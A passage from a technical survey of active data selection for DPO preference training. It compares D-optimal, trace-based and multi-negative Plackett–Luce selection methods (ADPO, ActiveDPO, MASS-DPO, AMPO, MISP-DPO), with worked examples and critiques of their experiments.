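
Kveton and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error that the trained policy makes on any pair in the pool. Let $\hat\theta_n$ be the parameters that DPO learns from the $n$ selected pairs and $\theta_*$ the best possible parameters. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

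$$\max_i \big|\phi_i^{\top}(\hat\theta_n - \theta_*)\big| = \tilde O\!\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and other logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and doubling the number of features doubles the bound. The theorem applies to both algorithms. It does not show that either is better than random selection, since they give no corresponding bound for random pairs.

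*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, which introduced a related algorithm called APO, proves that in one difficult case, any method's final policy loses reward of at least order $d/\sqrt{T}$ with $d$ features and $T$ comparisons. This bound is on lost reward rather than the error on individual pairs, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they depend on $d$ and $T$ in the same way.

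The assumptions behind the ADPO bound are far from the conditions of ordinary DPO. One is that $|\phi^{\top}\theta|$ and $|b|$ are at most 1, which keeps the margin between $-2\beta$ and $2\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the weight $p(1-p)$ can then range from 0.105 to 0.25. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, it ranges only from 0.2475 to 0.25, so it barely affects which pair the algorithm picks. Real responses easily exceed the limit on $|b|$. In the worked example of the first section, the reference log-probabilities of the chosen response and candidate B were −120 and −95, so $b$ is −25.

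The algorithms can use each pair only once, so they may run out of informative ones. The proof therefore also assumes that no pair, including those already used, would be more than $\kappa$ times as informative as the best one remaining, where informativeness means $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\phi$. With only the three pairs in the example, $\kappa$ would have to be at least 3.2 after the first selection. A larger $\kappa$ weakens the bound, and Kveton and colleagues do not derive an upper limit on it.

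The theorem also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some value of $\theta$ reproduces their preferences exactly. More labels reduce plug-in errors but don't correct a wrong preference model. Suppose the best-fitting policy predicts that 98% of judges will prefer one response in a pair, but only 70% do. The average squared gradient weight is then $0.7 \times 0.3 + (0.98 - 0.70)^2 \approx 0.29$, about 15 times the information weight of 0.02. If this happened across many pairs, the ellipsoid would greatly understate the real uncertainty.

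### Tests against random selection

In their main test of the theory, Kveton and colleagues built artificial preferences from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled images. They chose one image category as preferred and made 65,536 pairs, each with one image from that category and one from another. An image network supplied 384 features, and a logistic regression simulated the judges. By design, this setup satisfies the assumption of a log-linear policy and a correct preference model.

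They compared ADPO and ADPO+ with three baselines: random selection, a simplified APO that leaves out $p(1-p)$, and a rule that picks the pairs with the largest difference in estimated reward. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 pairs ADPO+ needed to match the lowest maximum error of two of the baselines.

| Baseline | Pairs used by the baseline | Pairs ADPO+ needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 32,768 | fewer than 8,192 |
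| APO | 32,768 | fewer than 16,384 |

The results on CIFAR-100 showed the same trends. Using a quarter of the pairs would greatly reduce training but not labeling, because ADPO+ had used all 65,536 labels to estimate $p$. ADPO gives the fairer test of label efficiency because every label it uses is counted. Its maximum error was the second lowest and never worse than that of the three baselines. On the average error and the share of misranked pairs, it beat all three only at larger sample sizes.

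The language-model experiments are less conclusive. Kveton and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from Nectar, with two responses each, and trained Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3. They used 4,096 numbers from the model's last hidden layer as features. ADPO+ had the lowest loss and the widest implicit-reward margin, and ADPO was among the best three of the five methods at larger sample sizes. No method was clearly best in accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward. Across the five methods, accuracy was roughly 74% to 82% for Llama and 68% to 76% for Phi-3. Kveton and colleagues suggest that many of the responses are so similar in quality that small changes in the model reverse their order.

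The experiment's design also makes differences between selection methods hard to see. The largest selections contained about 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs, and any two selections of that size share at least 3,000. All the measures cover the full pool, including the pairs used in training, and none involves answers written by the trained models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model trained on D-optimal selections fits known preferences more closely, but not that it writes better answers.

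The negative result of Oh and colleagues does not settle the matter either, because they tested a different rule. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning they are the least predictable. It then takes the pairs with the largest implicit-reward margins. For a given feature difference, these pairs have the smallest $p(1-p)$, so D-optimal selection would rank them last.

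### Features that change during training

The log-linear policy is the assumption that fits real language models least well. A language model normalizes its probabilities at every token, so the normalizing constants of two different responses do not cancel. Its last layer also has a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary, not one parameter vector for whole responses. DPO usually changes the earlier layers as well, so the features change during training, and a pair that looks redundant in the original features may not be redundant later.

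Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the fixed features with gradients of the implicit reward in the current model. For a pair, they use

$$g = \nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla_\theta\, \hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

and select the pair with the largest $g^{\top}V^{-1}g$, where $V$ adds up $gg^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected. For a log-linear policy, $g$ is simply $\beta\phi$, so this extends the same idea to a whole network. The rule leaves out $p(1-p)$. To keep $V$ to a manageable size, Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights and project them at random to 8,192 dimensions. They also scale every gradient to length 1, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones.

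The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarize Reddit posts and write long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of them for labelling. Models trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs selected by two other methods, one of which was APO. The features alone do not explain the advantage over APO, because APO selected from the original responses while ActiveDPO selected from fresh ones. The same reward model provided both the labels and the final scores, so the results show how efficiently the policy learned that model's preferences rather than people's.

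Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the information in a pair depends on the model being trained. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B on each of two sets of example answers, then trained both copies on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. A trainer who computes information with one model and then trains another, or who never updates the features, may therefore select the wrong pairs.

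### Precise parameters or correct rankings

D-optimality aims for precise estimates of all parameters. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that this is the wrong goal for preferences. They want a reward model to rank every pair correctly, which requires only the sign of each margin. They object that D-optimality considers how wide the intervals around the margins are, but not where they lie relative to zero. If a margin lies between 1 and 5, its sign is clear, and a narrower interval would not change the ranking. If another lies between −0.2 and 0.3, its interval is much narrower, but its sign is still unknown.

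Their example has $d$ pairs, each of which depends on its own parameter. One pair has a small margin $\epsilon$, and the rest have margin 1. A rule that always measures the pair with the widest interval spreads the comparisons almost evenly, and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ of them to get every sign right. A rule that stops measuring a pair once its sign is clear needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 comparisons and the second needs 200. D-optimality does no better than the first rule here, because the determinant is the product of the information about each parameter, and this product is largest when every pair receives an equal share of the comparisons, whatever the values of $p$.

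Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule that picks the pair for which the half-width of the interval exceeds the estimated margin by the most. They tested it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues by training a linear reward model on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2, in batches of 50 comparisons. The new rule did best throughout. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved little, while picking the pairs with margins closest to zero was slow at first and caught up later. When the trained reward models were used to choose the best of eight responses, the new rule's lead over D-optimal selection was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals for comparisons with the baselines included zero. Zhao and Jun think their D-optimal baseline stalled because it doesn't use the labels it collects. ADPO uses its labels to update $p$, so it might stall less.

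DPO also depends on the sizes of reward differences as well as their signs, because its optimal policy weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 in the difference between two rewards changes the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of 2.7, even if their order is right. This favours D-optimality over a rule that only determines the order of the rewards, but it does not make precision equally valuable for every parameter. Han and colleagues instead choose comparisons for the quality of the final policy.

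## How are several rejected responses chosen for one prompt?

A developer who has scored 15 responses to a prompt has one winner and 14 losers, but ordinary DPO pairs the winner with only one loser. Training on 14 separate pairs would use all the losers, but it would take much more compute, and many of the losers may be nearly identical. Some developers instead compare the winner with a small set of losers at once, so they must choose which losers to include.

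### A loss for one winner and several losers

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. A judge picks the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then removes it and picks the next best from the remainder in the same way. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for complete rankings of this kind. Usually the trainer knows only the winner, and the order of the losers is unknown or unreliable. *Mult-DPO* (2026) shows that summing over all possible orders of the losers removes them from the formula, leaving only the judge's first pick. Let $y_0$ be the chosen response and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ the rejected ones. Then

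$$P(y_0 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

Putting the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one set:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_0)}\Big).$$

With $K = 1$ this is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the implicit-reward margin. That equals $-\log\sigma(m)$, the ordinary DPO loss.

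Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced this loss as Softmax-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. They trained a language model to pick a user's next film, book or song from a list of candidates, with the user's real next choice as the chosen response and randomly drawn items as the rejected ones. On LastFM, a music dataset, the model's first pick was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 45.1% for the best earlier method based on language models. That method used no rejected items, so the gap shows the value of preference training more than that of using several rejected items. *STAIF* (2026) applies the same loss to following complex instructions.

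### Harder negatives get more weight

Let $p_j$ be response $j$'s share of the sum in the denominator, $p_j = e^{\hat r_j} / \sum_k e^{\hat r_k}$. Turning numbers into shares like this is the softmax function. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\Big[(1-p_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big].$$

Training pushes the chosen response up with weight $1-p_0$ and pushes the rejected responses down with the same total weight, divided in proportion to their shares. In the worked example from the first section, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.5, candidate A has −0.8 and candidate B has 0.2. Their shares are 0.50, 0.14 and 0.37, so the loss pushes B down 2.7 times as hard as A. Two separate DPO pairs would give B only twice the weight of A.

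MC-PO's kernel draws its rejected responses with the same probabilities. The Plackett–Luce loss computes the average over the whole set instead of sampling from it, which requires running the model on every response. It also has the same limitations as the kernel. It weights all rejected responses equally at the start of training, and later gives more weight to those that have gained probability, which are not necessarily the most likely ones.

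False negatives, meaning rejected responses that are as good as the chosen one, are a greater danger in a set than in a pair. If each rejected response independently has a 10% chance of being a false negative, a set of three contains at least one 27% of the time, and a set of 15 contains at least one 79% of the time. The rest of the data tends to raise a false negative's probability, so the softmax can push it down more than the other rejected responses.

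### Does it help to add more?

More negatives change the training even if they bring nothing new. Suppose that the chosen response leads every negative by the same margin $m$. The weight on the chosen response is then

$$1 - p_0 = \sigma(\log K - m).$$

At the start of training, the weight on the chosen response's gradient is 0.50 with one negative and 0.94 with 15. At a margin of 4, where a DPO pair has almost no effect on the model, the weight is 0.02 with one negative and 0.22 with 15. A larger set therefore raises the chosen response's probability more strongly and for longer. An experiment that varies the number of negatives, $K$, without retuning the learning rate and $\beta$ can't separate this effect from any benefit of variety.

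Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three losses on LastFM with 1 to 19 negatives in *DynamicPO*. Direct multi-preference optimization (DMPO) compares the chosen item with the average implicit reward of the negatives. MPPO is another loss for several negatives. The table shows how often (in %) the model ranked the right item first. The last column adds a selection method described below.

| Loss | Best number of negatives | Score at that number | Score with 19 | Score with 19, after selection |
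|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 3 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| MPPO | 5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| Softmax-DPO | 19 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

Only Softmax-DPO kept improving as the number of negatives grew, starting from 63.9% with one. The test set contains only about 122 listening histories, so each score has a standard error of around 4 points, and the rise could be partly chance.

Averaging plausibly explains DMPO's decline, though, since easy negatives can hide a hard one. Suppose the chosen item has an implicit reward of 0.5, one rejected item has 1, and nine others have −5. The model still prefers the first rejected item to the chosen one, but the ten rejected items average −4.4, which leaves a comfortable margin of 4.9. DMPO therefore pushes the hard item down with a weight of only 0.0007, compared with 0.61 for Softmax-DPO. Hu and colleagues saw a corresponding pattern during DMPO training.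 The loss fell while the share of negatives that the model found at least nearly as likely as the chosen item rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

Their method keeps only the negatives with a higher log-probability than the chosen item. If there are none, it sorts the negatives into three clusters by log-probability and keeps the highest cluster. It keeps an average of 3.4 negatives out of 15. The method also adjusts $\beta$ for each negative, but selection accounts for most of the benefit. With DMPO on LastFM, the full method scored 66.6%, and removing the $\beta$ adjustment lowered the score to 65.9%. Removing selection instead lowered it to 58.8%, almost the same as plain DMPO.

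The larger datasets give a better measure of how much this selection adds to each loss. Here all three losses start with 15 negatives.

| Loss | Goodreads, all | Goodreads, selected | Steam, all | Steam, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 53.5 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 69.9 |
| MPPO | 69.9 | 72.3 | 76.1 | 80.7 |
| Softmax-DPO | 67.8 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 70.0 |

Selecting hard negatives greatly improved DMPO but raised Softmax-DPO by less than a point. These experiments used $\beta = 1$, at which the softmax already concentrates the weight on a few negatives. If one item's log-probability has risen by 10 more than another's, it gets 22,000 times the weight. At the $\beta = 0.1$ common for chat models, the ratio would be 2.7, so separate selection might matter more there. The Plackett–Luce form isn't always the best loss, since MPPO beat it on both datasets.

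If the loss already accounts for the difficulty of each negative, selection could still help by removing redundant ones, because the softmax gives each of two identical hard negatives a full share of the weight.

### The information in a set

The Fisher information shows how much a duplicate is worth. As in the previous section, assume a log-linear policy with a feature vector $\phi_j$ for each response. The implicit reward of response $j$ is then $\beta\phi_j^{\top}\theta$ plus terms that either do not depend on $\theta$ or are the same for every response to the prompt. Let $\bar\phi = \sum_j p_j\phi_j$ be the average feature vector under the softmax probabilities. Differentiating the loss twice gives

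$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \beta\,(\bar\phi - \phi_0), \qquad \nabla^2_\theta\,\ell = \beta^2 \sum_{j=0}^{K} p_j\,(\phi_j - \bar\phi)(\phi_j - \bar\phi)^{\top}.$$

The second derivative is $\beta^2$ times the covariance matrix of the features over all the responses, including the chosen one, with each response weighted by $p_j$. It does not depend on which response was chosen. With $K = 1$, it reduces to the formula for a pair, $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^{\top}$, where $\phi$ is the difference between the two feature vectors.

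Take $\beta = 1$, two features, a chosen response at $(0,0)$ and equal probabilities for all responses. With negatives at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each probability is 1/3 and the information matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2/9 & -1/9 \\ -1/9 & 2/9 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $4/81 - 1/81 = 1/27$. The table compares this set with others.

| Negatives | Determinant |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1/27 ≈ 0.037 |
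| (1, 0) twice | 0 |
| (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1/16 ≈ 0.063 |

Two copies of $(1,0)$ give no information about the second parameter, so the determinant is zero. More surprisingly, the third row shows that adding a copy to a good set makes it worse. Only one of the four responses can win, and if two are identical, a larger share of the probability goes to outcomes that give no information about the second parameter.

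Difficulty also enters the determinant. For two negatives and two features it equals

$$\beta^4\, p_0\, p_1\, p_2\, A^2,$$

where $A$ is the area of the parallelogram spanned by $\phi_1 - \phi_0$ and $\phi_2 - \phi_0$. If the policy has already lowered the implicit reward of the negative at $(0,1)$ to 3 below the other two responses, the product of the probabilities falls from 0.037 to 0.006. That negative would need to lie about 2.5 times as far out to make up for the loss. A D-optimal set therefore needs negatives that point in different directions and that still compete with the chosen response.

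Greedy selection is harder to justify here than for separate pairs. The 63% guarantee applies to *SPICE* (2026), which selects instruction data for fine-tuning, because its information matrix is a sum over the selected examples. The covariance of a set of negatives isn't such a sum, because each new negative changes all the probabilities and the average. Adding a negative can also lower the determinant. A trainer could recover the guarantee by computing the probabilities and the average once, over the whole pool, and keeping them fixed, but the objective would then no longer exactly match the loss on the selected set.

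### Choosing a compact set with MASS-DPO

*MASS-DPO* (Surana, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of design to the choice of rejected responses. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a D-optimal design for the Plackett–Luce model to decide which few items people should compare. In MASS-DPO, the preferred response is already known, and the design is used to choose which rejected responses to train against.

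For each prompt, MASS-DPO selects a small subset of the pool of negative responses by maximizing the log-determinant of a Fisher information matrix derived for the Plackett–Luce loss. This favours responses with different gradients, the directions in which they would move the model, and avoids near-duplicates. Similarity in gradients doesn't always match similarity in wording. For example, two wrong answers with no words in common may move the model in the same direction.

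Suppose a greedy search uses such an objective and starts, as in ADPO, from a small multiple of the identity matrix, here 0.1. The pool of negatives holds $(1,0)$, an exact copy of it, and $(0,1)$, the chosen response is at $(0,0)$, and all implicit rewards are equal. If the search takes $(1,0)$ first, the determinant rises from 0.010 to 0.035. Adding $(0,1)$ would then raise it to 0.091, while adding the copy would lower it to 0.032, so the search takes $(0,1)$. Adding the copy next would lower the determinant to 0.085, so the search could stop with two of the three negatives.

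Using fewer rejected responses reduces the computation in each training step, because the model has to process every response in the set. But selecting them with exact gradients for every candidate takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool once, so the trainer saves computation only by using an approximation, such as features from the last hidden layer, or by reusing one selection over several passes. The saving would also be larger for chat responses of several hundred words than for song titles.

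Surana and colleagues tested MASS-DPO with three model families on two recommendation datasets, MovieLens and LastFM, and two multiple-choice question sets, MedMCQA (medicine) and QASC (school science). Accuracy was 54.0% on MovieLens, 71.3% on MedMCQA and 73.6% on QASC, and on LastFM the right item came first in 57.1% of cases. They found that MASS-DPO matched or beat existing methods in accuracy, ranked the right items higher, and needed substantially fewer rejected responses. Some of the accuracy results are ties, so the case for the method depends partly on its efficiency. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. For example, the LastFM result is about 10 points below that of Hu and colleagues' Softmax-DPO run, but differences in models and set-up could explain this.

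None of these tasks involves open-ended helpfulness or safety. The model picks an item or an option, and its choice is checked against the correct answer or what the user did next. The pools may also be small. A MedMCQA question has four options, so if the negatives are the other options, there are only three. In open-ended writing, a pool of sampled responses often contains many rewordings of the same answer, which should make redundancy a bigger problem and selection more useful. But the pool also contains more false negatives, and a rule that selects for unusual gradients can't separate them from true negatives.

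### Covering different kinds of bad answers

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, study open-ended responses and look for rejected ones that differ in meaning. Their method, active multi-preference optimization, samples many responses from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, and turns each into a vector with a text encoder. The highest-scoring response is the chosen one. The loss compares it with $k$ rejected responses through a softmax. It uses the policy's own log-probabilities instead of ratios to a reference policy, and adds a term that depends on each response's reward.

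Gupta and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the negatives:

- **Bottom-K** takes the $k$ responses with the lowest rewards.
- **Coreset** groups the responses into $k$ clusters by meaning and takes the lowest-scoring response from each.
- **Opt-Select** looks for $k$ responses that lie close to as many bad responses as possible.

Opt-Select rests on an assumption about how probabilities spread. If training reduces the probability of one response to zero, a response at distance $d$ from it can keep a probability of at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. Pushing down one response thus suppresses its neighbours too. The rule picks the set $S$ that minimizes

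$$\sum_i e^{\bar r - r_i}\, \min_{j \in S} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of response $i$, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Each response counts by its distance from the nearest selected negative, and worse responses count for more. Finding the exact minimum is an integer program, so Gupta and colleagues also offer a quicker search that starts from a random set and swaps responses in and out as long as the total falls.

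The three rules can choose completely different responses. In this invented example, a single number represents the meaning of each response, and the trainer wants two rejected responses.

| Response | Position | Reward | Bottom-K | Coreset | Opt-Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | selected | selected | – |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | selected | – | selected |
| C | 2 | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| D | 10 | 0.5 | – | selected | – |
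| E | 11 | 0.6 | – | – | selected |
| F (chosen) | 12 | 0.9 | – | – | – |

Bottom-K takes two similar responses and ignores the group on the right. Coreset takes the worst response from each group, and Opt-Select takes the most central. Opt-Select's second negative, E, is the best of the remaining responses and is very close to the chosen response, F. Opt-Select assumes that suppressing a response also suppresses those near it, so suppressing E should also suppress F. Nothing in the objective prevents this, and the work on likelihood displacement suggests that it is a real danger.

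*AMPO* reports a 52% win rate over GPT-4o on AlpacaEval with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This result combines the effects of fresh sampling, a new loss, more negatives and the selection rule, so we can't tell from it how much diversity contributed. Comparing Coreset with Bottom-K is more informative because both use the same chosen response, loss and number of negatives. But spreading the negatives over clusters also raises their average reward, from 0.15 to 0.30 in the example. Xiao and colleagues found that moderately bad negatives worked better than the very worst in large pools, so Coreset could win even if diversity didn't help. A fair control would use negatives with the same rewards as Coreset's but from fewer clusters.

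### Varied images as negatives

*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Such models often hallucinate, describing things that are not in the image. The method, MISP-DPO, keeps the text of the answer fixed and varies the image. One term of its loss has the Plackett–Luce form and trains the model to give the answer a higher probability with the right image than with any of three wrong ones. A second term is ordinary DPO on a pair of text responses.

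The wrong images come from COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs. Selection proceeds as follows:

1. An encoder called CLIP turns the prompt and each image into vectors, and the method computes how each candidate differs from the right image.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, learns to represent these differences.
3. Each candidate gets a score that is high if its difference from the right image is large or if the autoencoder reproduces that difference badly.
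4. A greedy search picks three images, adding to each score a bonus for being unlike the images already picked.

For a photograph of a fruit cake, the selected images included other kinds of cake, sandwiches, and a scene with a cake in the background. Li and colleagues call these images hard negatives, but the score favours images that differ strongly from the right one, so they may not be hard for the model to distinguish from it.

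The method also uses importance sampling, dividing each image's weight in the gradient by the probability $q$ of having selected it. This corrects for a rule that draws some images more often than others, so that the average gradient matches that of the full pool. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the images are random draws from $q$. However, the greedy search always picks the highest-scoring images, so the proof does not apply to the actual procedure. A perfect correction would also leave the average gradient unchanged whichever images the rule favoured, so selection could only make the gradient less noisy.

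Li and colleagues include a control with three random COCO images, which holds the number of negatives constant. The table gives hallucination rates on MMHal-Bench, where lower is better, and accuracy on HallusionBench, both in percent.

| Model | Test | DPO on text only | Three random images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench | 37.5 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | HallusionBench | 55.6 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
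| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMHal-Bench | 11.5 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench | 69.9 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMHal-Bench | 18.8 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | HallusionBench | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.5 |

Adding three random images to text-only DPO helps little, and it raises the hallucination rate for the larger Qwen model. The gains therefore don't come from more negatives alone. Selected images beat random ones by small amounts in every row. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the gaps there are three to five answers.

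In another comparison, three images chosen for their similarity to the right one did no better overall than random images, and worse than MISP-DPO. Performance peaked at three negatives, and with five it fell on HallusionBench. A reviewer for the ICLR 2026 conference, which accepted the paper, asked why extra images should hurt when the selection rule is supposed to prevent redundancy. Li and colleagues replied that the first two or three images already cover the main differences, so further ones mostly repeat them and add noise. The determinant of 1/32 in the earlier table shows that this is possible, at least in theory.

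The same reviewer asked for a test with a single negative per method, to separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the number of negatives. Li and colleagues declined, saying their method is designed for three, but provided other ablations for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Version | HallusionBench | POPE | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.5 | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Random images | 65.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
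| Simple average instead of the Plackett–Luce loss | 64.3 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
| Text loss only | 63.5 | 85.4 | 71.7 |
| Image loss only | 61.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 |

Replacing the loss lowers scores at least as much as replacing the selected images, except on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail. The MMVP result is doubtful because the 2025 preprint reverses the two scores, giving 74.3 for random images and 72.0 for the full method. The "text loss only" version should also behave much like text-only DPO, but it scores 1.7 points lower on HallusionBench, a gap three times as large as the effect of selecting the images.

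None of the versions keeps the difference score and drops the diversity bonus, so the ablations cannot separate their effects. A test of diversity alone would compare sets of negatives that match in number and difficulty and differ only in how similar the negatives within each set are. The effect of the whole selection rule also seems to be specific to hallucination. On SEED-Bench, a broader test of image understanding that Li and colleagues added for the reviewers, MISP-DPO beat random images by 0.35 points on LLaVA, 0.02 on the larger Qwen model and 0.07 on the smaller one.

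## Which pairs should be judged when nobody yet knows which response is worse?

Most of the rules described so far start from responses that a judge has already scored or compared. When human labels are scarce, the developer has to pick a pair first, and the judge then decides which of the two becomes the rejected response.

Before anyone has judged a pair, the developer can't aim for a bad negative or a hard one, because either response might win. The pair has to be worth labelling whichever response wins, so its value is an average over both outcomes, as in the Fisher information of a comparison. The developer also loses control over the chosen response. If both responses in an informative pair are poor, DPO still trains the model towards the winner, and Pan and colleagues found that poor chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve.

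ADPO updates its estimates as labels arrive, but annotation teams usually work through large batches prepared in advance. For this reason, Han and colleagues choose all their pairs before labeling starts.

### A design as a distribution over pairs

Han and colleagues first sample a pool of responses to each prompt from the reference policy. A design $D$ then assigns a probability to every pair of responses to the same prompt, which avoids a search through trillions of possible subsets of pairs. The developer draws $n$ pairs with these probabilities, has people judge them, and trains a policy on the results with DPO. The best design produces the policy that scores highest on average on the RLHF objective $J$, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy.

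Take a log-linear policy again, with feature vectors $\phi$. For a pair $e$ of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $g_e = \beta\,(\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2))$, which measures how the implicit-reward margin responds to a change in the parameters. The theory uses two matrices:

$$\Sigma_D = \sum_e D(e)\, g_e g_e^{\top}, \qquad I = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi^*}\,\phi(x,y)\big].$$

$\Sigma_D$ measures how precisely the comparisons determine each combination of parameters. $I$ measures how much each combination matters to the best policy $\pi^*$. $I$ is large for features that vary a lot among that policy's answers to the same prompt, and close to zero for features that its answers almost always share.

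A short calculation connects the matrices to the quality of the trained policy. If the trained parameters miss the best ones by a small $\Delta$, the policy loses about $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^{\top} I \Delta$ on the objective. After $n$ comparisons, the covariance of $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_D^{-1}/n$. The average loss is therefore roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big),$$

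where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Han and colleagues choose the design that makes this trace as small as possible.

They prove that, once $n$ is large enough, the DPO policy's loss is with high probability at most a constant times the trace divided by $n$. They also prove that no other method of learning a policy from the same comparisons can have an average loss below $\beta/2n$ times the trace, where the average is over a prior distribution for the true parameters. Both bounds depend on $n$ and the design in the same way, so the trace determines how the design affects the loss, up to constant factors.

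Those factors can still be large. $\Sigma_D$ omits the weight $p(1-p)$ because the proof assumes bounded rewards and absorbs the weight into the constants. A pair in which one response wins 98% of the time has only a thirteenth of the weight of an evenly matched pair, but the criterion doesn't account for this difference.

### How the ranking differs from D-optimality

A D-optimal design minimizes the largest prediction variance over all the candidates. The trace instead averages the variance of the estimated reward over the answers that the policy is likely to write, so errors about answers the policy almost never writes have little effect on it.

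Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that answers have two independent yes-or-no features. Half of the policy's answers include a worked example, and 1% are in verse. The diagonal entries of $I$ are the variances of these features, 0.25 and about 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, the designer labels only pairs that differ in exactly one feature. If a share $w$ of the pairs differ in whether they include a worked example, the determinant of $\Sigma_D$ is $w(1-w)$, which is largest at $w = 1/2$. The trace is $0.25/w + 0.01/(1-w)$, which is smallest at $w = 5/6$.

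| Way of choosing pairs | Pairs that differ in the worked example | Pairs that differ in verse | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 50% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Smallest trace | 83% | 17% | 0.36 |
| Two random answers from the policy | 50% | 2% | 1.00 |

The predicted loss is proportional to the trace divided by the number of labels. To reach the same loss, the D-optimal design needs 1.4 times as many labels as the design with the smallest trace, and random pairs need 2.8 times as many. Random pairs waste almost half of the labels on answers that differ in neither feature. But they divide their information between the features in proportion to how much the policy's answers vary in each, which is one reason they are a respectable baseline.

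The two criteria can also disagree about which pair to label next. In the earlier example of greedy selection, the trainer already had four times as much information about the first parameter as about the second. D-optimality then favoured the pair $(0,1)$, with a gain of 0.223, over $(1,0)$, with a gain of 0.061. The trace criterion favours $(1,0)$ instead, because with the variances above, labelling it would reduce the trace by 0.0037, compared with 0.0020 for $(0,1)$.

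Because $I$ describes the best policy, which nobody has before training, Han and colleagues compute it from the reference policy instead. They prove that the resulting design is nearly as good if the two policies are close, but the policies may be far apart. Suppose people like verse, so it adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, which leaves the shares in the table unchanged, the best policy multiplies the odds of verse by $e^5 \approx 148$ and writes it about 60% of the time. Verse should then get almost half of the labels, as it does in the D-optimal design, but a design based on the reference policy gives it only a sixth. D-optimality is the safer choice when the reference policy is far from the final one.

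### Testing the trace criterion

The synthetic experiments by Han and colleagues satisfy the theory's assumptions and use known rewards, so the loss on the objective can be measured exactly. In the simplest experiment, the policy is a list of probabilities for a fixed set of items. The design computed from the reference policy did almost as well as one computed from the true parameters. Uniformly random pairs needed more labels. Pairs drawn in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities did badly and hardly improved with more labels, presumably because the same few common items kept appearing in them. The true rewards in this test were close together, which favours the approximation because it keeps the best policy near the reference.

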